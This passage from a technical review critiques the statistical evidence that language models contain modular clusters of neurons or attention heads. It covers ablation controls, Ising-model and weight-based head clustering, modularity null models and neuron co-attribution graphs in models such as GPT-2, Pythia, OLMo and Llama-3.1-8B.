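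The second argument is doubtful because of an apparent copying error. For the networks trained without dropout and the penalty, the paper prints the same figures for the ablation tests as for the visualisation tests. The figures probably belong to the visualisation tests, since their standard errors are small, like those of the other visualisation results. If so, there are no ablation results for these networks, and the visualisation results count against the argument. For clusters based on activity, the effect measure was 1.03 to 1.05 without dropout and the penalty, compared with 1.33 to 1.38 with them. That would fit Lange and colleagues' suspicion that dropout produces near-copies.

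Researchers could address several of these problems by choosing each random group to match the subcluster's weights, its average activity and the damage caused by ablating its neurons one at a time. They could also shuffle the neurons among all the subclusters in a layer, keeping the subcluster sizes fixed, and recompute F for each shuffle. This would avoid assuming that subclusters are independent, which is doubtful because each neuron can belong to only one subcluster.

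Casper and colleagues later described image classifiers as often "locally specialized", meaning that distinct groups of neurons perform sub-tasks. Filan is more cautious, saying that some but not all of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. The evidence supports Filan's description, though some of the importance may only reflect strong neurons being grouped together. The evidence does not show that the same groups return after retraining. Hod and colleagues obtained five p-values from the five copies of each smaller network, but did not match subclusters between copies.

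## Attention-head clusters that pass one test and fail another

Xu extended the comparison with random groups to language models, testing attention heads instead of the neurons that Hod and colleagues had studied. Two of the three models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, use all their weights on every token (a word or part of a word). The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them, so the model uses only about one billion of its seven billion weights on each token.

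### From attention patterns to a cluster

An attention head spreads its attention over the current and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Xu gave each model 2,000 texts and recorded each head's largest weight at one position in each text. A large value means the head is focusing on some token, no matter which. Xu then marked each head +1 on the texts where this value was above the head's own median and −1 on the rest. Every head is therefore +1 on half the texts, and two heads can look related only if they tend to focus on the same texts or on opposite ones.

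To measure these relations, Xu adapted a method that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, had applied to learned features. It fits a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

log-odds that head i is +1 = 2hᵢ + 2 × (sum over the other heads j of Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the mark of head j, and hᵢ is head i's own tendency towards +1. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how much head j's mark shifts the odds for head i when all other marks are fixed.

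Suppose heads B and C each have a coupling of 0.5 with head A and none with each other. Each then matches A on 73% of texts, and they match each other on 61%. Counting matches would link B and C, but the Ising model gives them a coupling of zero. The model can only correct for a common cause if that cause is one of the heads. If a neuron drives both B and C, they will have a coupling even if they do unrelated things with their inputs.

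Spectral clustering then groups the heads, using the absolute values of the couplings as link weights. Xu tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters and kept the number whose clusters best matched an existing set of labels, as measured by ARI. The labels follow a rule from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). For example, a head counts as a previous-token head if its attention to the previous token is at least 30 times what it would be if the head attended to all tokens equally.

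Xu selected one cluster from the chosen grouping to ablate. The selection score multiplies three quantities: the share of the cluster's labelled heads that have its most common label, the strength of the couplings inside the cluster relative to those leading out of it, and a factor for size.

Xu ablated the cluster by setting its heads' outputs to zero and measured the change in loss, in accuracy and in the target logit, which is the raw score the model gives the correct token before converting scores into probabilities. The controls were five random sets of the same number of heads. To pass, a cluster must raise the loss and lower the other two measures, at least one z-score must exceed about 1.8, and at most one control may raise the loss as much as the cluster does. The last two conditions are lenient. A random set of heads would meet the limit on controls a third of the time. On any one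 measure, its z-score would exceed 1.8 in the damaging direction about 9% of the time, even if the effects followed a bell curve.

### Four passes and one failure

Xu used ordinary and synthetic text. Each synthetic text contains a pair of random tokens, A B, among filler and ends with a second A, so the correct next token is B. The figures for OLMoE cover the 637 texts on which Xu found that model's cluster.

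| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, controls (mean ± SD) | Change in target logit | z on loss / accuracy / logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 | 1.83 / −1.97 / −2.68 | pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 | 2.05 / −1.16 / −2.06 | weak pass |
| OLMo, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 | 36.4 / −50.6 / −50.9 | pass |
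| Pythia, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 | 1.95 / −9.9 / −52.5 | pass |
| OLMoE, ordinary | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 | −5.64 / −0.22 / −2.97 | fail |

The five OLMo heads in the first test are all in the first layer and attend mainly to the current token. Removing all 16 heads in that layer raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only these five raised it slightly more. Xu concludes that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution to the task, and that the other eleven contribute almost nothing or duplicate them. Duplication seems more likely, because removing five of the other eleven raised the loss by 0.60 on average.

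The model got only 20 of the 2,000 texts right before the ablation and 5 after it. Its loss before the ablation was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 it would get by guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens that A and B can be. Pythia's was 9.92. The synthetic tests therefore measure damage to an ability that both models barely have.

Pythia's cluster on synthetic text has 25 heads across seven layers, including ten previous-token heads, two that attend to the current token and many with no clear type. Removing all 25 did 72% as much damage as removing all 56 heads in those layers. Xu considers the cluster too diffuse to call a circuit and includes it as an example of a weak pass.

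### Large z-scores from similar controls

The z-score of 36 for OLMo on ordinary text is large mostly because the five controls had similar effects, each lowering the loss by 0.07 to 0.18.

Psychologists who compare one unusual person with a handful of controls have a way to allow for such a poorly known spread. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person with synesthesia, uses a modified t-test by Crawford and Howell, because z-scores exaggerate how unusual the person is when there are fewer than 50 controls. For n controls,

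t = z / √(1 + 1/n)

and the p-value comes from a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with Autism*, another case study, describes.

With five controls, a z of 36.4 becomes a t of 33, and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the roughly 10⁻²⁹⁰ that a normal distribution would give. For the other three passes, the p-values on loss rise from 0.02–0.03 to 0.07–0.09. These figures still assume that the controls follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, ranking each cluster against its five controls gives a p-value of 1/6 per test. But all four clusters raised the loss more than any of their controls did, which would happen by chance once in 1,296 times if the tests were independent, so the clusters probably do differ from their controls in some way.

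One likely difference between the tests is the depth of the control heads. In the two synthetic tests, the controls came from the same layers as the cluster, but for the tests on ordinary text, Xu describes drawing them from all the heads outside the cluster. OLMo's ten heads are all in the first two of its 16 layers, where a random set of ten would have only about one head. Every later layer takes input from the early ones, so removing any ten early heads may do more damage than removing ten scattered heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* matches its controls by layer for this reason. Testing random sets from OLMo's first two layers would show how much of the gap remains after matching for depth.

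### A lower logit without a lower probability

On ordinary text, ablating Pythia's cluster hardly changed the loss but lowered the target logit by 3.00, which gave the largest z-score of all. Xu interprets this as redundancy, meaning that the nine heads matter for the correct token but later layers partly rebuild what is missing and keep the loss stable. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure in future tests, once all three measures have moved in the right direction.

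The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation:

loss = log(sum of e^logit over all tokens) − target logit

If the target logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the log-sum-exp of the logits must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' logits therefore fell by nearly as much as the correct token's. Lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so a drop in the target logit alone does not show that the prediction got worse. Xu describes the 3.00 as a drop in the correct token's log-probability, but the average log-probability is the negative of the loss, and it fell by only 0.05.

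Accuracy is better evidence here. It fell from 27.9% to 21.1% (z = −9.9), so the nine heads seem to matter more than the random sets, though the difference in depth could again explain the result.

### Real statistical structure in heads that do not help

On synthetic text, OLMoE's clusters agreed with the head labels about as well as the other models' clusters did, with an ARI of 0.193. On ordinary text the ARI fell to 0.006. Xu suspected that heads behave differently depending on which experts are active, and that pooling all the texts averages out these differences. To test this, Xu used k-means to sort the 2,000 texts into four groups by their routing and fitted a separate Ising model to each group. The ARI was 0.191 in the largest group, which had 637 texts, and 0.083 or less in the other three.

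The best of four noisy results will tend to be high even if routing is irrelevant. Xu therefore assigned the texts to four groups at random, repeated the whole analysis and kept the highest ARI. Over ten random partitions, this value averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. The observed 0.191 is about three standard deviations above that average. With ten null samples, a p-value calculated by counting cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. The modified t-test gives about 0.009, but it assumes a normal distribution, which the highest of several values seldom follows.

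This null model is good because it repeats the fitting, the clustering and the choice of the best group. However, it does not keep the group sizes. Random groups have about 500 texts each, and a 637-text group gives a somewhat more precise fit. It also does not isolate routing, because the routing groups also differ in how predictable their texts are. OLMoE had an average loss of 4.20 on the 637 texts and 7.65 on the rest. Sorting the texts by predictability, without looking at the experts, might have worked as well.

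Xu then reclustered the heads within the 637 texts and ablated the most isolated cluster, which had 22 heads in eight layers. If the cluster were a working part of the model, removing it should raise the loss, especially on those texts. Instead, the loss fell by 0.65 on them and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random sets of 22 heads also lowered the loss, but only by 0.08 and 0.20.

The two results are compatible. The head labels record which tokens a head attends to, and the clusters record which texts make it focus. Both are descriptions of attention patterns and neither uses the model's output, so a high ARI shows only that the two descriptions agree. Heads that share a focus may still contribute nothing useful to the output. The ARI also describes a grouping of all 256 heads, whereas the ablation tested one cluster of 22 heads, only 2 of which had labels.

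Xu concludes that the 22 heads mostly contribute noise. On the 637 texts, however, the target logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Xu writes that no measure moved in the direction of damage, but under the rules of the test, both of these changes were in that direction. The target logit also fell further than in the controls, and Xu counted a similar fall as evidence of damage in Pythia. If we disregard the target logit in both models, the cluster still fails the test, because the loss fell and accuracy changed no more than it did with random heads.

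Loss can also fall without a reduction in noise. A loss of 7.65 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 0.05%. Any ablation that makes the model less sure of its wrong answers can lower such a loss without producing more right answers, and accuracy on these texts rose by only 1.2 points. Xu also argues that removing a real circuit for one kind of text cannot improve predictions on another kind, which seems too strong. Heads that copy earlier tokens, for example, could improve predictions on repetitive text but worsen them on other text.

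Xu acknowledges that zeroing outputs is a destructive form of ablation, and that a gentler form, such as mean ablation, might reverse the contrast between OLMoE and the other two models. The contrast also rests on a single mixture-of-experts model and one way of sorting its texts.

### Labels, other clusters and other texts

The labels helped to choose both the number of clusters and the cluster to ablate, although Xu calls the method unsupervised and stresses that the clustering itself never uses them. Because the labels come from attention patterns and not from ablation, this is less circular than picking the heads whose removal does the most damage. But it is unclear whether the clustering added anything, since a researcher with the labels could ablate the labelled heads directly. Testing whether the cluster matters beyond its labels would require control heads with the same labels from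 the same layers.

In each of the four tests on OLMo and Pythia, Xu ablated only one of the six to twelve clusters. The results therefore support claims about the selected clusters but not about the groupings as a whole, because nobody has tested most of the clusters.

The clusters also changed with the input. When Xu compared the clusters from synthetic and ordinary text in the same model, the ARI was between 0.00 and 0.15, so the groupings have little in common. Xu accepts that they depend on the text. Two heads may well work together on only one kind of text, but then anyone who claims they form a module has to say which kind.

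For OLMo and Pythia, mutual information, a simpler measure of how much one head's mark reveals about another's, gave about twice as much agreement with the labels as the Ising model did. Xu kept the Ising model to keep the method comparable with that of Bhalla and colleagues, and did not ablate the clusters that mutual information would have produced.

### How much random controls can vary

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* unintentionally shows the risk of using few controls. Xu screened the heads of the same three models for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. In Pythia 1B, ablating the eleven heads that passed a loose version of the screen cut accuracy on the synthetic task from 4.05% to zero. Ablating the only control, a random set with as many heads in each layer as the eleven, raised accuracy to 36.05%.

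Xu then drew eight more random sets for each model.

| Model | Normal accuracy | First control | Mean of eight more | SD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |

The first control was typical for OLMo, but for Pythia it gave the highest accuracy of nine controls. Accuracy under the other eight ranged from a sixth of normal to seven times normal. Xu looked for heads that could explain the jump but found no consistent mechanism, and advises using at least five controls whenever one has a large or surprising effect.

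Even five random controls may be too few. Two of Pythia's nine controls gave an accuracy of 28% or more. A random draw of five of the nine would miss both one time in six, and random ablations would then appear to have small and similar effects. The z-score of 36 rests on five tightly grouped controls that could be the result of such a draw, although they come from a different model and different texts.

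The sweep does not overturn the result for induction heads. Ablating the selected heads left no accuracy, while all nine controls left some. The selected heads therefore had the largest effect of the ten ablations, which gives a p-value of 1/10.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

Ablation can show that a model needs certain heads, but researchers often go on to claim what those heads compute. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such claims in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven to eight billion weights. For each kind of question (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times), Quirke ablated heads one at a time and, rather than clustering them, selected the five whose removal hurt performance on that kind most relative to the other kinds.

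Quirke then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs, and it did so with 76% to 93% accuracy. In 441 of 468 comparisons, the structure of the outputs also matched the real question labels better than it matched 95% of shuffled labels. But random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question just as well or better, so the information is present in the selected heads but not specific to them.

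Quirke next ablated a head and then restored its normal output, either only while the model read the prompt or only while it produced the answer. If restoring the output during the prompt repairs the damage, the model needs the head while reading the prompt.

For the last test, Quirke copied a head's output from one prompt into another that asked for a different operation. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model's answer towards the sum. Quirke required the copy to change the model's preferred answer and to have a larger effect than control copies between questions that shared an operation or an answer.

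Five heads selected in Qwen for clock times passed a removal test, but the leading head failed a test of whether it carried the arithmetic operation. Removing all five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock questions and by at most 0.486 on the other kinds. Restoring the leading head's output during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke copied this head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But copying between two questions with the same operation raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.338, and even impossible answers became more likely. The copy had therefore brought over general content from the first prompt rather than the operation.

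Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three checks, and all eight failed this one. In five cases, the copied output had almost no effect or moved the scores in the wrong direction. In the other three, the controls moved the scores about as much as the copied output did. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

The transfer tests may also miss real effects. To check this, Quirke added a direction in Qwen's residual stream already known to carry a task to prompts that did not state the task clearly. Success rose from 27% to 80%. Adding it had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, which are closer to the transfer tests. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention could override an explicit instruction, but only one of three training seeds produced a strong signal to copy.

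A head can also be necessary without carrying an instruction. For example, it might track which numbers the prompt contains, and its output would then be useless or disruptive in a prompt with other numbers. Quirke's results are evidence against any of these heads being the part that selects addition, but a head that fails the transfer test may still belong to a group that the model needs.

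## Repeating the clustering of GPT-2's attention heads and moving to other models

Xu's clusters changed with the text because Xu built them from what the heads did on particular inputs. Wang avoids this by building clusters from the weights alone. The "communication map" records which heads can pass information to which others, regardless of the text. Wang groups the heads by these links and then tests one of the groups by ablation. The main model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

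### Three channels between heads

A head in an earlier layer (the writer) can affect a head in a later layer (the reader) through the residual stream. The reader computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it could attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query, and the values of those tokens determine its output. The writer can therefore change where the reader attends, by changing its keys (K-composition) or queries (Q-composition), or what it passes on, by changing its values (V-composition).

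For each channel, Wang measures how well the two heads match:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that produces the writer's output, R is the matrix through which the reader takes its input in that channel, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each head used only one direction in the stream, C would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Heads in GPT-2 use up to 64 directions each, so C² is an average of squared cosines, weighted by how strongly each head uses each direction. If the two heads had random orientations, C² would average 1/768, because the stream has 768 dimensions.

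That chance level is too easy to beat. Averaged over the three channels, 47% of GPT-2's head pairs are at least two standard deviations above it. Wang therefore compares each pair with other pairs in the same channel that are the same number of layers apart:

z = (C − median C of those pairs) / (1.4826 × median distance from that median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. With means and standard deviations instead of medians, the strongest couplings inflate the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the links disappear.

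Wang converts the z-scores to p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, which keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections. A connection that passes is unusually strong for trained heads of its kind, but Wang acknowledges that the model may never use it.

Two heads get a link if at least one channel passes, and the link's weight is the number of channels that pass. The resulting graph has 717 links among 133 heads. The other 11 heads have no links.

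### How the Louvain method divides the graph

Wang divides the graph with the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). Every unit starts as its own cluster. The program takes the units one at a time and calculates how much Q would rise if the unit joined each neighbouring cluster:

gain in Q = e/M − dk/(2M²)

M is the total link weight in the graph, e is the weight of the links between the unit and the cluster, k is the unit's total link weight, and d is the cluster's. The program puts the unit in the cluster where the gain is largest, and cycles through the units until no single move raises Q. It then turns each cluster into a single point, adds up the link weights between clusters, and repeats the procedure on this smaller graph until Q stops rising.

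The result depends on the order in which the program processes the units, which changes with the algorithm seed. In preliminary tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order had little effect on Q, but the clusters can still differ. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, D, E and F are too, and a seventh unit, X, has one link to C and one to D. Adding X to either triangle raises Q by 0.016, to 0.37. The triangles stay intact whatever the order, but X can end up in either. The ARI between the two results is only 0.42, even though only X changes clusters.

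### Ten runs on the same graph

With the first algorithm seed, Wang found five clusters, of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and a Q of 0.283. Each cluster spans at least eight of the 12 layers. Over ten seeds, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and the program returned five clusters nine times and six clusters once. The ARI between the first partition and each of the other nine averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. If the differences came from heads moving to other clusters at random, an ARI of 0.84 would mean about nine of the 133 heads had moved, and 0.67 would mean about nineteen.

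The heads that most interested Wang were grouped the same way in every run. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) requires induction heads both to attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one and to raise the logit of the token they attend to. Wang scored heads only on their attention, using repeated random text, and took the top five. All five were in the same cluster in every run. So were two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the Mary-and-John task, but the third was never in a cluster with them.

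Chakraborty, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Constant Communities in Complex Networks*, explain how a cluster can have a stable core and an unstable boundary. They reran Louvain on eight real networks, changing the order of the points up to 5,000 times, and found groups that stayed together in every run while other points switched clusters. Some of these groups had more links to the outside than within. They stayed together because their outside links were spread over several clusters, with fewer links to any one cluster than within the group. By this reasoning, a head with four links to its own cluster and two to each of three others will tend to stay, while a head with three links to each of two clusters can switch, as X does.

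The induction heads plausibly form such a core because all five have the same strongest writer in the K channel, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), which attends to the previous token. L4H11 can mark each position with the token that came before, and an induction head can then attend to positions marked with the current token.

Ten runs may be too few to identify a core. In most of the networks that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, the number of stable groups settled within 100 orderings, but in an email network and a power grid, the groups kept breaking up until almost every point was on its own.

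The five induction heads all fell in one cluster of the first partition, which would happen about once in 440 times for five heads picked at random from the 133. That is reasonable evidence that the links reflect something about induction, although a fairer comparison would pick heads from the same layers as the induction heads. The other nine runs add little evidence because they use the same graph. The third name-mover head was left out as consistently as the other two were included, although all three do the same job, so a stable boundary can still separate heads with the same function.

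### A modularity score that a random graph could reach

Wang does not report comparing Q with its value in random graphs, including ones that preserve each head's number of links. The random orientations described above test single connections, not whether the connections form clusters.

Existing formulas give a rough idea of what such a comparison would show. The one from Guimerà and colleagues gives a Q of about 0.27 for a random graph with 133 points and 717 links. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, allow for points with different numbers of links:

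expected Q = 0.97 × (average of √k) / (average of k)

Here k is the number of links a head has, which averages 10.8. If every head had the same number, the expected Q for a random graph would be 0.30, and unequal numbers would lower it. Wang's values of 0.264 to 0.285 are therefore about what a random graph would give.

These estimates could be off in either direction. They ignore the link weights, and including them would probably raise the expected Q. They also describe the best possible division, which Louvain may not find. Unlike an ordinary random graph, the head graph cannot have links between heads in the same layer, and the share of eligible pairs with a link rises from 6.4% for adjacent layers to 12.5% for the first and last layers. A suitable null test would repeatedly rewire the links at random, keeping each head's number of links and the layers that each link connects, and run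 Louvain on each rewired graph. Until someone does this, it remains possible that the five clusters are no more distinct than those in a graph without modules.

The rewired graphs would also provide a baseline for the ARI of 0.84. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) makes this kind of comparison and reports that high-scoring partitions of the real brain networks were much more similar to one another than those of the null networks were, although the real networks' partitions still differed substantially. The head graph may not behave the same way.

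An otherwise unstructured graph can contain one real cluster and still have an ordinary Q, because Q sums the contributions of all the clusters. The case for the induction cluster therefore depends mainly on ablation.

### Removing the induction cluster

Wang tested copying with prompts of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, so Wang measured copying as the drop in loss from the first half to the second. For GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21, a drop of 12.40. Wang then mean-ablated groups of heads and calculated how much of this drop disappeared.

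Ablating all 30 heads in the induction cluster removed 94.7% of the gain. Ablating five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. Five random sets are too few to rule out chance by counting how many match the cluster's effect, but the gap is so large that chance is a poor explanation. The loss on the first half barely changed, so the ablation stopped most of the copying without making the model much worse at handling random tokens.

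Ablating a cluster that contains all the top induction heads was likely to do more damage than ablating a random set, so ablating only the cluster's other 25 heads is a better test. That destroyed 72.9% of the gain, compared with at most 3.5% for those heads' own controls. Ablating only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%. Wang concludes that the rest of the cluster contains redundant machinery that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

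A further breakdown supports this. Ablating L4H11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Evidently, L4H11 and some of the 24 can replace one another. By contrast, the separate losses from ablating the five induction heads and these 25 add up to 134%, more than the loss from ablating everything. This would happen if the two sets carried out successive steps of the same process, since breaking either step would stop the copying.

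The 24 heads did not stand out on their own, because ablating one of their control sets destroyed 36.1% of the gain. Wang ablated only one of the five clusters and measured only one ability. Ablating the cluster raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so it probably does more than copy random tokens, but Wang doesn't report how much ablating the random sets changed that loss.

### Five more models

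Wang repeated the ablation on five other models, using one algorithm seed for each, so the stability of their clusters is unknown. In each model, Wang chose the cluster with the highest concentration of induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the copying gain that each ablation destroyed. Layer-matched controls have the same number of heads in each layer as the cluster, while size-matched controls come from anywhere outside the cluster. Both control figures are medians of five sets.

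| Model | Cluster size / all heads | Top five induction heads in cluster | Top five only | Cluster without them | Whole cluster | Layer-matched | Size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 / 144 | 5 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 / 384 | 5 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 / 720 | 4 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 / 144 | 5 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
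| Pythia-160m | 25 / 144 | 3 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 / 1,024 | 4 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The replication is clearest in GPT-2-medium. Its cluster has only 12% of the heads, and neither kind of control did much damage. In Pythia-160m, ablating the cluster also did far more damage than the controls did, though slightly less than ablating the cluster without its induction heads.

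In GPT-2-large, the cluster contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing that many heads at random destroyed a fifth or more of the gain. Ablating the cluster destroyed more than 100% of the gain, because the model became worse on the second half of the prompt than on the first. But the damage was not confined to copying. The loss on the first half, where there is nothing to copy, rose from 12.56 to 14.73, and the loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the cluster's role in copying and how much is due to the model no longer working.

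A proper layer-matched control is impossible in Pythia-2.8B because the cluster includes more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. Wang had to complete each control with heads from the cluster itself, so 222 of the 443 heads in the control also belong to the cluster. The 90.5% may only reflect that ablating half the cluster is enough to stop copying.

The size-matched controls avoid this overlap, and their low figure means the model can copy without most of the heads outside the cluster. But a cluster with 43% of a model's heads does little to narrow down where copying happens. A random set of 443 heads would contain at least four of the top five induction heads about 11% of the time.

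Only two of the 32 heads in GPT-Neo's small cluster had to appear in the layer-matched controls, so overlap cannot be the main reason those controls destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Wang suggests that the model's residual stream is unusually fragile, with 43% of its variance in a single dimension. Deleting two random dimensions of the stream destroyed between 60% and 98% of the gain. When nearly any intervention stops the copying, ablating the cluster cannot do much more damage than ablating its controls. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than as evidence. Ablating smaller parts of the cluster, with controls of the same size, might restore a measurable difference.

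Outside GPT-Neo, the broad result holds at every size Wang tested, up to 2.8 billion weights. Links in the weights identify a cluster of heads that matters far more for copying than an equal number of heads elsewhere. The top five induction heads account for most of the gain in GPT-2 small but less than 5% of it in the two larger GPT-2 models. Wang attributes this to other heads compensating, though larger models may also have more than five good induction heads. Size is not the only factor, since the top five still account for 41.3% in Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in the table.

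The size of the cluster also varies between models, from 12% of the heads in GPT-2-medium to 43% in Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-2.8B's graph is denser, with about 7.6% of candidate connections passing the selection rule compared with 3.7% in GPT-2 small, which may lead Louvain to form larger clusters. Wang also never matched heads between models, so the table shows only that each model has a cluster that meets the same description, which is weaker than finding the same cluster again. It also does not show whether any of these clusters would return after retraining.

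## Thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B against a shuffled baseline

Wang ablated one cluster of attention heads in each of six models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested thousands of clusters in a single model and compared them with shuffled clusters. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, has eight billion weights and 32 layers, and the units are the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

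### From attributions to a graph

Shilov and colleagues gave the model ten million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical texts. They also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours that small sets of neurons were already known to handle. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's prediction of the next token:

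attribution = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt, and p is the model's probability for its top prediction. The gradient is the change in log p per unit of activity, so multiplying it by h estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an attribution of 0.6.

Shilov and colleagues checked these estimates against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to addition. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average attribution on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. Forty random neurons from the layer would include 0.08 of them on average.

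For each prompt, they then kept the five neurons with the highest attribution in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons in all. Each of these layers contributes five neurons even when it hardly matters for the prompt. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons.

Two neurons get a link if they appear together in the lists for at least five prompts, and if that number is unusually high given how often each appears alone. This second condition is a null model, in which each neuron keeps its frequency but appears independently of the others. The usual z-score for such a comparison is

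z = (c − E) / √E

where c is the number of prompts that list both neurons and E is the number expected by chance. If two neurons each appear in 1% of a million prompts, E is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 100, and the standard deviation is about 10. The pair reaches the threshold that Shilov and colleagues chose, a z of 8, if it appears together 180 times.

Such a null model could also fix the number of neurons listed for each prompt. In *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, Catalano and Mantegna (2026) compared models with and without this kind of constraint and found that the main correction to the expected count depends on how much those numbers vary. Here every prompt has 150 listed neurons, so leaving out the constraint makes little difference to the expected count.

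### Why rare pairs pass more easily

A z cutoff of 8 is much less strict for rare pairs than it sounds. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that z-scores greatly exaggerate the significance of rare events. If an event is expected 0.1 times in a 100-word text, the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5%, but the normal approximation gives 0.22%.

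The first 30 layers have 430,080 neurons, which form about 92 billion pairs. Shilov and colleagues do not estimate how many of these pairs would be linked by chance, but the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a rough estimate. The last column below shows how many unrelated pairs would be linked if all 92 billion had the same expected count.

| Expected count | Count needed for a link | Chance for one unrelated pair | Links by chance among 92 billion pairs |
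|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.04 |
| 10 | 36 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.08 |

The threshold is weakest for pairs with an expected count of about 0.3, which need only five joint appearances to pass. For even rarer pairs, the minimum of five is the main constraint. Without it, a pair with an expected count of 0.01 would pass after a single joint appearance, with a z of 9.9.

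Many real pairs probably fall in the weak range. The average expected count over all pairs is about 1.2, and a few very common neurons raise it. The number of chance links depends on how the frequencies are distributed, which Shilov and colleagues do not report.

Setting the threshold by probability instead of z would treat common and rare pairs alike. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) divides 0.01 by the number of pairs and links only pairs whose joint count has a probability below the result. With 92 billion pairs, a pair with an expected count of 100 would need 183 joint appearances instead of 180, but one with an expected count of 0.3 would need 11 instead of 5.

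### Leiden clustering at six resolutions

The chance links do less harm than their number suggests, because the clustering step requires much stronger links. Shilov and colleagues use the z-scores as link weights and look for the grouping that maximises the constant Potts model, a score that Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proposed in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*:

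score = sum over clusters of [ link weight inside the cluster − γ × number of pairs in the cluster ]

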